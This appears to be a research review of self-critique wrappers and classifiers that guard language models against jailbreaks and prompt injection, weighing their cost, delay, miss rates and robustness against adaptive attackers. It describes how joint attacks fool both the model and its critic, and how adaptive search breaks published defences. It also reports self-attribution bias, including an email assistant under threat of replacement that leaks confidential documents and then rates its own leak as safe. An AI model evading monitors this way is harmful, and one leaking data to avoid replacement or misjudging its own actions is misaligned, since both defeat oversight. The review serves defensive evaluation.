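The guard asks the model to grade the request twice from 0 to 100, for how malicious it is and for how benign it is. SelfGrader doesn't wait for the model to write a number. It reads the probability that the model gives to each possible number and calculates the average, which produces a maliciousness score s⁺ and a benignness score s⁻. The final score is

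s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻)

and the guard blocks the request if s is above 50. This needs access to token probabilities.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfGrader cut the average attack success rate from 9.98% to 0.11%. Several separately trained guards did worse on the same attacks. The success rate was 8.79% with Llama Guard checking the answers and 4.78% with GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving its verdict. But these guards blocked fewer harmless prompts. Averaged over four sets of harmless prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.92% for SelfGrader, 0.80% for GuardReasoner and 0.25% for Llama Guard. SelfGrader blocked 6.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

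Zhang and colleagues also report how many attacks each guard lets through, whether or not the base model refuses them. Llama Guard passed 98% of the attacks, but most of what it passed was refusals, which a guard that reads answers should pass. It stopped only about 12% of the attacks that had beaten the base model, which is the more useful figure.

The most important result for designers of wrappers comes from taking SelfGrader apart:

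| Version | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 9.98% | not applicable |
| Complete SelfGrader | 0.11% | 1.91% |
| Without scored examples | 7.32% | 0.70% |
| Asking only how malicious the request is | 0.05% | 29.26% |
| Asking only how benign it is | 8.08% | 0.17% |

The scored examples are sample requests with the grades they should receive. GPT-5 wrote them, and the researchers checked them. Without these examples the same model stopped only about a quarter of the successful attacks, so most of the protection came from showing the model how to grade. The wording of the prompt mattered just as much, since a guard prompted to check only for malice blocked nearly a third of harmless prompts.

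A weak model may also be a weak judge. SelfGrader cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, from 55% to 7%. But for human-written jailbreaks shared online, the rate fell only from 47% to 25%.

### Why the results differ, and what they say about frontier models

The same attack can vary widely in strength between studies. GCG, an optimised character string, never worked on undefended Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Mia and colleagues, but it succeeded 73.9% of the time on the same model in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. The gap was even larger on Vicuna-13B, where GCG succeeded 89% of the time in the SelfGrader tests and never in *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026). The SelfGrader team searched for a new string for each model over 500 rounds, while other researchers may have reused existing strings or searched less hard. If an attack fails on the undefended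 model, testing a defence against it can't show any gain.

The number of attacks that self-critique has to catch also depends on the base model. *GUARD-SLM* reports average attack success on ten undefended open models, using the same nine kinds of attack as the larger comparison. The rates ranged from 33% on Llama-2-13B to 74% on Yi-6B. Larger models were usually harder to attack, but Vicuna's rate rose from 55% at 7 billion parameters to 64% at 13 billion. With a critic of fixed quality, a wrapper would have more than twice as many successful attacks to catch on Yi-6B as on Llama-2-13B.

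Some of the remaining differences probably come from what the critic reads. Some critics see only the answer and others also see the request, and different disguises work against each. The terms "self-evaluation" and "self-examination" therefore cover several designs, which may fail on different attacks.

None of these comparisons tests a frontier model, and how the gain would change on one is hard to predict. A stronger model is likely to be a better critic, but it also refuses more attacks without one. That leaves fewer for the critic to stop, and those that remain were good enough to get past better training. The marginal gain can never exceed a₀, so on a model that already refuses nearly every known attack, even a perfect critic would add almost nothing in a fixed test.

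The closest evidence from a frontier developer is Anthropic's trial of self-assessment as a live filter, which stopped about a third of otherwise successful attacks. Self-evaluation stopped a larger share on Llama, but Anthropic's attackers could adjust to each block. Deployers can learn from the small open models to watch for the effects of wording, examples and chance variation, but those results are a poor basis for predicting the size of the gain on a frontier model.

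### What each kind of check costs

The computation a wrapper adds depends mainly on how much text the critic has to read and write. Consider a conversation of 10,000 tokens that leads to an 800-token answer. Suppose that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, that each instruction to the critic takes 60 tokens, and that a short verdict takes 10. If reading one token costs one unit, the original answer costs

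10,000 + 5 × 800 = 14,000 units

When a follow-up review happens in the same conversation, the KV cache lets the model read only the new instruction. Reviewing the whole exchange in a fresh context adds 10,800 tokens of reading. A round of critique and rewriting might need 300 tokens for the critique and 800 for the new answer, which raises total output from 800 tokens to 1,900.

| Check | New tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra cost |
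|---|---|---|---|
| Short verdict in the same conversation | 60 | 10 | 0.8% |
| Short verdict in a fresh context, answer only | 860 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Short verdict in a fresh context, whole exchange | 10,860 | 10 | 78% |
| Critique and rewrite in the same conversation | 120 | 1,100 | 40% |

Before any charge for stored tokens, the follow-up verdict costs about a hundredth as much as a fresh reading of the whole exchange. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reading stored tokens, the follow-up verdict costs 8.5% extra and the rewrite 56%.

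In a long conversation, the fresh-context review is even more expensive relative to the answer, because by the later turns most of the earlier text is in the base model's cache and costs little to reuse. If 9,800 of the 10,000 tokens were already stored at a tenth of the price, the answer would cost about 5,200 units and the fresh-context review about 10,900, roughly twice as much.

These figures assume that the critic gives its verdict immediately, but a reasoning model may reason at length first. In the study by Mia and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B used about 1,020 reasoning tokens on an average request. A critic that used that many before its 10-token verdict would add 37% to the cost, even if caching were free. To keep the cost low, a deployer has to switch off or limit the critic's reasoning, and should test the critic in that form because its accuracy may fall.

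Deployers can save money by rewriting only the answers that fail a short check. If 5% of answers fail, asking for a follow-up verdict on every answer and fully critiquing and rewriting the failures would add about 3% to the cost. Using a smaller critic that costs a tenth as much per token as the base model would also cut the added cost of the fresh-context review of the whole exchange from 78% to about 8%.

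Published measurements are little help in checking this arithmetic. In the comparison of 16 defences, self-evaluation and the self-reminder have the same token count on Qwen to two decimal places, even though self-evaluation needs an extra verdict. On Llama, self-evaluation has a slightly lower count than no defence at all. The totals probably leave out the critic's tokens.

### The delay from holding back an answer

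Chat services usually show an answer while the model is writing it. A wrapper that must approve the complete answer first can't do this, and users notice the loss much more than the time the critic takes.

Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50. Without a wrapper, the user sees the first word after about 1 second and the last after 17. With a short follow-up verdict, the user sees nothing for a little over 17 seconds, though the verdict itself takes only a fraction of a second. A fresh-context review of the whole exchange raises the wait to about 18 seconds. If the wrapper always criticises and rewrites, the user waits about 39 seconds, and longer if the critic also checks the new version.

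The jailbreak studies don't capture this effect because they measure response time to the end of the answer. Self-evaluation added only 0.8 seconds to Llama's average response time of 13.6 seconds, but the delay could seem much longer to a user who would otherwise have started reading after the first second.

A wrapper can shorten the wait by checking the answer in pieces. If it releases 100 tokens at a time, the first piece appears after about 3 seconds. The full answer takes eight short verdicts, which add roughly 6% to computation if reusing the cache adds none. But the user may already have part of a harmful answer when the critic flags it. Judging only the request avoids most of the wait, since the check can run while the model starts its answer. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds, slightly less than the 0.86 seconds Llama took to respond. But this method can't catch harm that appears only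 in the answer.

Holding back the answer until the critique finishes does little harm for email drafts or overnight batch work, because nobody is watching the words appear. The delay matters much more for live chat, and most of all for voice assistants, where 17 seconds of silence would make the product unusable.

### A test that would settle the point for a deployer

A deployer can measure how much protection self-critique adds by saving the base model's answers to a set of known attacks and running the critic on them. This removes the chance variation that affected the published comparisons, because the critic reviews the same answers that count as failures without it. The deployer should use the production model, system prompt and tools, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

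The test also needs a run with a safety reminder and no wrapper. If the reminder works, the wrapper's value depends on how many of the remaining failures the critic stops. A wrapper that seems to help an unprotected model a lot may add little to one with a better system prompt. A separately trained classifier should judge the same saved answers, so the deployer can compare its catches and false alarms with the critic's.

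Measuring how much a critic adds takes many attempts when the base model already resists most attacks. If known attacks succeed 2% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce about 20 failures. If the critic stops half of them, the true share it stops could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. With 10,000 attempts and 200 failures, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. Both ranges assume that the attempts are independent, which isn't the case when many are versions of one request.

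Deployers can best measure false positives on their own harmless traffic, with extra harmless examples from subjects that sound dangerous. If the critic blocks none of 3,000 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. Deployers should also record the time until the user sees the first word, the total computing cost and, for an agent, every unsafe action it takes before the critic's verdict.

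The result would support relying on a self-critique wrapper if the wrapper stopped most of the failures that the reminder didn't prevent, while adding few refusals and a tolerable delay. If a classifier caught the same failures with fewer false alarms, the deployer would have little reason to let the critic block anything. If the critic caught failures that the classifier missed but flagged too many harmless answers, it would still be worth running in the background.

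## Whether self-critique holds against attackers who adapt to it

Self-critique that stops known attacks may do much worse once attackers know about it. Its supporters expect it to hold up because an attack has to get past the model twice. People who prefer separate classifiers reply that getting past the same model twice may not be much harder than getting past it once.

### One input, two conditions

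The attacker usually controls only the input, x. The base model turns it into an answer, y, and the attack succeeds only if y is harmful and the critic passes it:

P(success | x) = P(y is harmful | x) × P(critic passes y | y is harmful, x)

An attacker who doesn't know about the self-critique step looks for an input that is likely to produce a harmful response, while an adaptive attacker looks for one that is likely to produce a harmful response that the critic also misses. A fixed test therefore measures how often the critic misses harmful responses only on inputs that nobody chose to mislead it.

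If some input makes both probabilities close to 1, all the wrapper does is force the attacker to search for longer.

Using the same weights to answer and to critique can shorten that search. A story that makes a request seem legitimate may lead the model both to comply and to approve its answer afterwards. Attackers can also test prompts against the critic, because anyone with an account or a copy of the weights has access to the same model, whereas a developer can keep a separate classifier private. In October 2025, the security company HiddenLayer showed that one kind of attack could defeat both a model and a guardrail built on the same type of model, according to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025).

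The critic is still a real obstacle when the input that best elicits a harmful answer is not the one that best gets it past the critic. A trick that gets the model to start agreeably may not affect the critic's verdict. A disguise that hides an answer's purpose from the critic may also make the answer less useful, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

### A joint attack on the base model and the critic

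The most direct test of self-critique against adaptive attackers is now old. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* used 100 harmful requests and attacks that add an optimised string of characters. When the string targeted only the base model, Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded 95% of the time without a critic and almost never with one. The researchers then optimised strings against the base model and the critic together. The table shows the results when Vicuna acted as its own critic. Each row gives the most successful of several joint attacks.

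| What the critic read | Attack on the base model only | Attack on both | Harmful answers before the critic's check, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0% | 59% | 61% |
| Answer only | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Request and answer | 3% | 49% | 57% |

The critic went from catching nearly every harmful answer to passing 59 of 61 in the first row, all 67 in the second and 49 of 57 in the third. Most of the remaining protection came from the base model. Strings that also had to get past the critic worked less well on the base model, drawing out a harmful answer 57% to 67% of the time instead of 95%.

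Some other critics resisted attacks better. When Llama 2 judged its own answers together with the requests, 6% of attacks succeeded, although the base model gave harmful answers to 48%. GPT-4, judging Vicuna's answers, let through at most 10%, but the researchers couldn't optimise attacks directly against GPT-4's weights. Llama Guard 2, a trained classifier, did no better than self-critique against an attack that reached the critic through the base model's answer. It let through 28% of attempts, compared with 21% for Vicuna, when both also read the request.

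The defended model always did better than the undefended one, which the researchers find reassuring. This is weak evidence, because a wrapper that only blocks responses could hardly do worse. The researchers also acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

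None of the 12 defences was a wrapper that asks a model to criticise and revise its answer. The closest was MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the same model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. If the model still takes the same actions, they probably came from instructions hidden in the material it read. Like self-critique, MELON calls the same model a second time, but it compares the model's actions across the two runs and doesn't ask the model to judge whether anything is harmful.

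Four of the defences were separate classifiers: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The others changed the prompt or trained the base model on known attacks, except for Data Sentinel, which used a specially trained detector with a secret test phrase.

The next table compares a fixed attack with an automated search of up to 800 queries. All the attacks are prompt injections against an agent.

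| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Separate classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Separate classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
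| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Second run of the same model | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed even with no defence, so only the adaptive results are informative. On Gemini, MELON blocked the fixed attack completely but lowered the adaptive search's success rate by only 11 percentage points. It also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks.

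Both kinds of safeguard therefore broke, so these results don't support either side's claim that its own approach survives. They are especially weak evidence against the best trained classifiers, because three of the four tested are small models that look for signs of injection in text. Anthropic's classifiers read whole exchanges, and paid attackers needed many hours to get past them.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. A deployer who uses an open-source toolkit with its example prompts gives attackers much of that information.

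### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

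MELON did better in the competition's detailed results than the headline result suggests. On one pair of tasks, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON in place. The share fell on five of the six models tested, while with the competition's other defences it often did not fall, or even rose. These rates depend heavily on who took part and how often they resubmitted a working attack, so they are only a rough guide.

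Even so, they show that a defence can eventually fail and still be useful. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 20 submissions for a 90% chance of success at the first rate and about 575 at the second. The difference matters little to someone who can send thousands of attempts unnoticed. But it might matter to an attacker with a single account if the deployer counts blocked attempts and closes the account after a few dozen.

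### SelfGrader's adaptive tests

The best recent numbers for a model guarding itself come from SelfGrader, which scores the user's request before the base model answers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three automated attacks that change their prompts in response to feedback from the model and the guard:

| Attack | No guard | SelfGrader | Llama Guard on answers | GuardReasoner on answers |
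|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search by another model (TAP) | 14% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| Automated prompt variation (LLM-Fuzzer) | 49% | 2% | 35% | 3% |
| Several attacking models over several turns (X-Teaming) | 91% | 0% | 85% | 76% |
| Average | 51.33% | 2.67% | 44.67% | 28.00% |

This strong result goes against the idea that a separate classifier must hold up better than the base model's own judgement. But the tree search still succeeded nearly half as often as without a guard. The average also depends heavily on the multi-turn attack, which SelfGrader blocked completely. An attack that never gets past the guard gets little feedback to improve later attempts, so its failure may partly reflect how the search works.

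Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking the guard directly, by searching for a string of characters that would make it allow a harmful request. None of these attacks succeeded against SelfGrader. But the string didn't help much against the other guards either, so this result doesn't show that SelfGrader is strong. Against Llama Guard, the same jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time with the string and 6.1% without it.

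The search also targeted a single output token, while SelfGrader bases its decision on a weighted average over many possible scores and two separate questions. The researchers see this as a reason for its robustness, and they may be right. But it also means nobody has yet published an attack on the score that decides whether SelfGrader blocks a request.

All of these tests used one small model and automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded in scenarios where their automated search had failed, so testing SelfGrader against human attackers would be much more informative than another automated test.

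### What the critic should read

Showing the critic the request as well as the answer gives it useful context, but also lets the attacker target the critic directly.

The joint-attack experiment allows a rough comparison of the two designs. When the attack reached the critic through the base model's answer, showing the critic the request as well cut the success rate from 67% to 21% on Vicuna and from 21% to 6% on Llama 2. But with the request in view, an attack sent directly to Vicuna succeeded 49% of the time. The critic that saw the request still had the better worst result, 49% against 67%, although hiding the request looks safer at first. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 100 requests and a few attacks on one model.

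An attacker can influence a judge using only the text under review. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on language models that score the quality of other models' work. The strongest attack, a fixed combination of known tricks, raised the score of a deliberately poor translation about 95% of the time. That figure counts any rise, whereas a safety critic would change its decision only if the shift crossed its threshold. When the judges had to choose between a poor translation and a good one, they failed to choose the good one about half the time.

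The judge's prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of judge. The same attack on Mistral-7B succeeded between 14% and 96% of the time, depending on the prompt. Li and colleagues found the best prompt by testing against one attack, and it also worked fairly well against two others. They did not test attackers who knew which defence was in place, so the improvement might not hold against them.

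One popular precaution is to mark off the attacker's text and tell the critic to treat it as material to inspect. This is easy in a fresh-context review but harder in a follow-up review, where the attacker's text stays in the conversation as user messages, which the model has learned to obey. Kim and colleagues found that marking helped against known jailbreaks in their critique-and-rewrite loop. But in tests by Li and colleagues, markers left attack success essentially unchanged, and Spotlighting, which also relies on markers, failed against 99% of adaptive attacks on Gemini. Marking seems worth doing because it needs almost no extra computation, but it doesn't reliably stop adaptive attacks.

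Deciding what the critic should read is harder with agents. To judge whether sending an email is part of the user's task, the critic may need to read the web page that prompted it, and that page may contain the injection. One alternative is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because the attacks would certainly fail in most of the scenarios. They also note that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

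A critic could use the same idea by comparing each proposed action with the user's request without reading the web page. It would catch an email to someone the user never mentioned. It would do worse when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document, because it couldn't tell which instructions were legitimate.

### Whether more reasoning makes the critic harder to fool

A critic that reasons before giving its verdict might detect a trick that it would miss if it gave a quick yes-or-no answer. Most of the evidence is about base models that reason before answering, so it applies only indirectly to critics.

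In OpenAI's early tests on tasks with clear rules, giving the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think often reduced attack success towards zero (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). These tasks included arithmetic problems with hostile instructions mixed in and web searches where pages contained planted commands.

Giving the model more time to think didn't reliably lower attackers' success rate on requests to misuse it. Attackers could often find wording for which an answer didn't clearly violate the safety policy, and more thought doesn't settle a question the policy leaves open. The researchers compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply the law, but it doesn't close loopholes in it.

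*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in 12 open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. The prompt in the injection test explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions, which the researchers think is the main reason more reasoning helped.

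*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested attacks that adapt over several turns and found that the same model resisted them substantially better with extended reasoning turned on. Model size made no consistent difference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when the base model is already robust, and that the benefit grows as the attacks come to resemble the model's training data. If that also holds for critics, a critic trained on attacks should gain more from extra computation than one that is only prompted.

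The results are less encouraging in the one study here that examines judges directly. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. Attacks raised the scores GPT-5 gave in about 83% of cases, though usually only slightly. They raised gpt-oss-120B's scores in 92% of cases and those of JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model trained to judge, in 62%.

Long reasoning also gives attackers more to exploit if they can read it. Wu and colleagues offer a simple model of the risk. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability over L tokens is at least

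1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 0.01%, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A wrapper can avoid this particular problem by discarding the critic's reasoning and keeping only the verdict. Hiding the reasoning also denies the attacker an explanation of why an answer failed, which would help them write the next attempt.

A deployer with a clear written rule, such as a ban on emailing people the user hasn't named, therefore has good reason to try a reasoning critic. When a request's harm depends on the user's purpose, a better rule or more context will probably help more than having the critic reason for longer.

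### What a convincing test would look like

Nobody seems to have published the experiment needed to answer this question, a well-resourced attack on a complete self-critique wrapper around a frontier model. The attackers should know the wrapper's code and the critic's instructions, because a defence that depends on keeping these secret may fail as soon as they leak. The attack should use both skilled people and automated searches, with enough money and time to continue after the first few hundred failures.

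The same attackers should have equal time against the base model alone, the base model with a safety reminder, and the base model with a separately trained classifier. Each safeguard's threshold should give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic, or the strictest safeguard will look the most robust. Attackers must also develop new attacks for each system, because reusing those found against the undefended model would make the experiment a fixed test again.

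For each attempt, testers should record separately whether the base model produced a harmful answer and whether the critic passed it. In the 2024 experiment, these separate records showed that the critic had almost stopped working while the overall attack success rate still looked tolerable. People should check the successful attacks by hand, because an attack that fools the critic may also fool a model that scores the results.

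Before anyone treats a failed attack as evidence of robustness, the same attack should also break a wrapper with a known weakness, which SelfGrader's character-string search never did. Evaluators should report the number of attempts and hours of work before the first success, as well as the share of attacks that succeed. A critic that multiplies the attacker's work by thirty could be valuable in a service that watches for repeated attempts, but nearly worthless for a model that attackers can run on their own computers.

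The last part of the test should begin after attackers break the wrapper. The deployer would rewrite the critic's instructions, the classifier's developer would retrain the classifier, and the attackers would try again. If the new instructions held up as long as the retrained classifier, the main argument for separate training would be much weaker. If attackers got past each new prompt within an hour, a deployer could not count on the wrapper to stop determined attackers.

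## Whether the critic misses what the model got wrong

A critic can miss a harmful answer even when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose a user asks how to remove a bathroom stain, and the base model suggests mixing two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas. If the model never learned about the gas, a critic with the same weights hasn't either and will pass the answer. If the model did learn about it but didn't use that information in its answer, the critic may catch the mistake. The three views differ on which case is more common.

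### The conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate, m, is how often the critic passes a harmful answer, counting only cases where the base model has already failed:

m = P(critic passes the answer | the answer is harmful)

If the critic misses a share m of the harmful answers that would otherwise reach users, a wrapper that blocks whatever the critic rejects stops the remaining 1 − m. In the comparison by Mia and colleagues, self-evaluation stopped about 48% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama, which suggests that m, the conditional miss rate, was about 52%.

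A critic's overall accuracy reveals almost nothing about m, because harmful answers are rare. If h is the share of answers that are harmful and f is the false-positive rate, then

accuracy = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − m)

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and two critics each wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the first misses 10% of harmful answers and the second misses 60%, their accuracies are 99.4% and 98.9%. A critic that passes every answer is 99.0% accurate, which is higher than the second critic's accuracy even though it catches no harmful answers.

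Testing the critic only on harmful texts solves that problem, but it can still overstate how many harmful answers the critic will catch in deployment. There, the critic has to catch the ones that the base model's own training failed to prevent, which are probably harder to recognise than most. If 90 of 100 harmful requests are plain and 10 are disguised, a critic that recognises 95% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones misses about 10% overall. But if the base model refuses every plain request and answers every disguised one, only the 10 disguised requests produce harmful answers, and the critic misses 6 of them.

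### The same action in three places

The format of the review can also raise the miss rate. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges the same action differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats:

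- **Same turn:** the model produces an answer and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the user asks for a rating of the model's earlier reply, as in a follow-up review.
- **Fresh context:** the user supplies the answer in a new conversation.

Because the action stays the same, a difference in ratings can't come from the model liking one piece of writing better than another.

In one coding task, models wrote patches for software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked. In a second coding task, the researchers put prompt injections in the code to get models to write insecure patches. They kept only the patches where the injection had worked, then asked the models to rate the security risk and decide whether to approve the change. All of these patches were insecure, so the approval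 rate is a conditional miss rate, the share of insecure patches that the models failed to reject.

The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. The researchers also used a simulated company in which an email assistant, under threat of replacement, could send confidential documents to outsiders.

### What the format changed

Khullar and colleagues summarise the coding results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

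When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 in the same turn. Drops of this size can matter a lot once a deployer sets a threshold. The last column of the table estimates their effect, assuming for simplicity that the ratings of working and broken patches follow bell curves of equal width.

| Where GPT-5 rated its patch | AUROC | Broken patches missed if 5% of working ones are flagged |
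|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 5% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% |

The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working patches, which made the two harder to tell apart. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed the same and the deployer could have fixed the problem by raising the pass mark.

In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format presented it as their own. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, since a fivefold rise could take approvals from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. Some of the most extreme individual changes occurred in the email task, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were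 five to ten times less common.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had produced the code. The test covered only one model and one task, but it gives deployers little reason to expect a longer critique to make up for a bad format.

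Telling the critic who wrote the code made little difference either. In a fresh context, attributing the patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a deployer probably can't remove it by adding a sentence about authorship to the critic's instructions.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts were simple. They did not study long, multi-turn agent sessions, and they had only limited evidence from cases where models take extremely harmful actions naturally. Only the code correctness task had an objective answer key. In the same-turn tests, the models had written the patches without knowing that a rating would follow, which may have made the bias smaller than in real use. None of the main tasks involved a user talking a chatbot into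 a harmful answer. The review format is the same in that case, so a similar effect is reasonable to expect, but these experiments don't measure its size.

### Why tests on other models' answers hide the bias

Evaluators usually test a critic by measuring how well it sorts a fixed set of good and bad answers. Those answers often come from other models or people, but self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges an answer it actually wrote.

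When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who saw this result might conclude that a follow-up review works as well as a fresh one, and so choose a threshold that misses far more bad patches than expected once the model reviews its own code.

That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so it can't isolate the effect of authorship. Khullar and colleagues therefore had the models rate one another's patches, and the bias appeared mostly when a model rated its own. This also makes it unlikely that the follow-up prompt simply made the models more lenient, because that should have raised their ratings of one another's patches too.

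The pattern has exceptions. Some bias appeared in the prepared computer-use scenarios, even though none of the tested models had generated the actions. In a test on essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the essay was presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B's rating was 2.42 points harsher. A developer who tested only on such essays could wrongly conclude that a follow-up review makes the critic too strict.

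LLM Self Defense judged each answer in a fresh call, so its success doesn't show that a follow-up question would catch the same answers.

### Three effects that resemble it

Researchers have measured several other ways models fail to recognise mistakes. These failures are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias, but each involves a different comparison.

| Effect | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
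| Self-attribution bias | Ratings of one action, presented as the model's own or as someone else's |
| Self-preference | The model's own answer against a different answer from another model |
| Family-level bias | A judge's treatment of models related to it and of unrelated models |
| Self-correction blind spot | How often a model corrects the same mistake in its own reply and in a user's message |

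A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified self-preference from unjustified by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons, and in 86% of those where its answer was wrong and the other model's was right. On factual questions, the figures were 52% and 73%.

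In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, the same model was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. It therefore looked like a good judge on average, even though it missed most of the mistakes a safeguard would need to catch. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answer more often.

However, a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be defending it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured its own writing, it should have chosen the replacement less often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Most of the rest came from judges that were unsure about questions they had also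 got wrong.

This result means that models favour their own writing less than researchers had thought, but the judge still picks the wrong answer. That is harder for deployers to fix than favouritism, because hiding who wrote an answer won't help a judge that can't tell whether the answer is correct.

A deployer who uses a smaller or larger model from the base model's family as the critic should expect it to miss some of the base model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade others on multiple-choice questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. This happened because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the wrong answer as correct.

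The self-correction blind spot is closest to self-attribution bias, because it also depends on where text appears in a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | mistake in its own reply) / P(correct | mistake in the user's message)

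If a model recovers from 80% of mistakes in a user's message but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui traces the blind spot to ordinary training conversations, which contain almost no examples of a speaker noticing and correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that the models often had the knowledge to correct it. The main tests used only answers that contained mistakes, so they don't show whether adding "Wait" would also make models change correct answers. The benefit of adding "Wait" may not carry over to safety verdicts, because Tsui measured whether a model repairs its answer as it continues writing, whereas Khullar and colleagues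 asked for a rating.

### Anthropic's self-assessment uses the follow-up format

Anthropic's self-assessment is a follow-up review, which saves computation by reusing the KV cache. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may choose follow-up questions to save computation and get worse monitoring as a result. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which began using self-assessment about three months after the paper appeared.

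The results don't contradict each other, because the two projects measured different things.

| | Self-attribution experiments | Anthropic's self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Mainly its own code and actions | Conversations with users, mainly for misuse |
| Training for the judging task | None | Supervised training and reinforcement learning |
| Standard of comparison | The same model in a fresh context | A stronger prompted classifier |
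| Use of the verdict | Rating or approving an action | Flagging conversations for human review |

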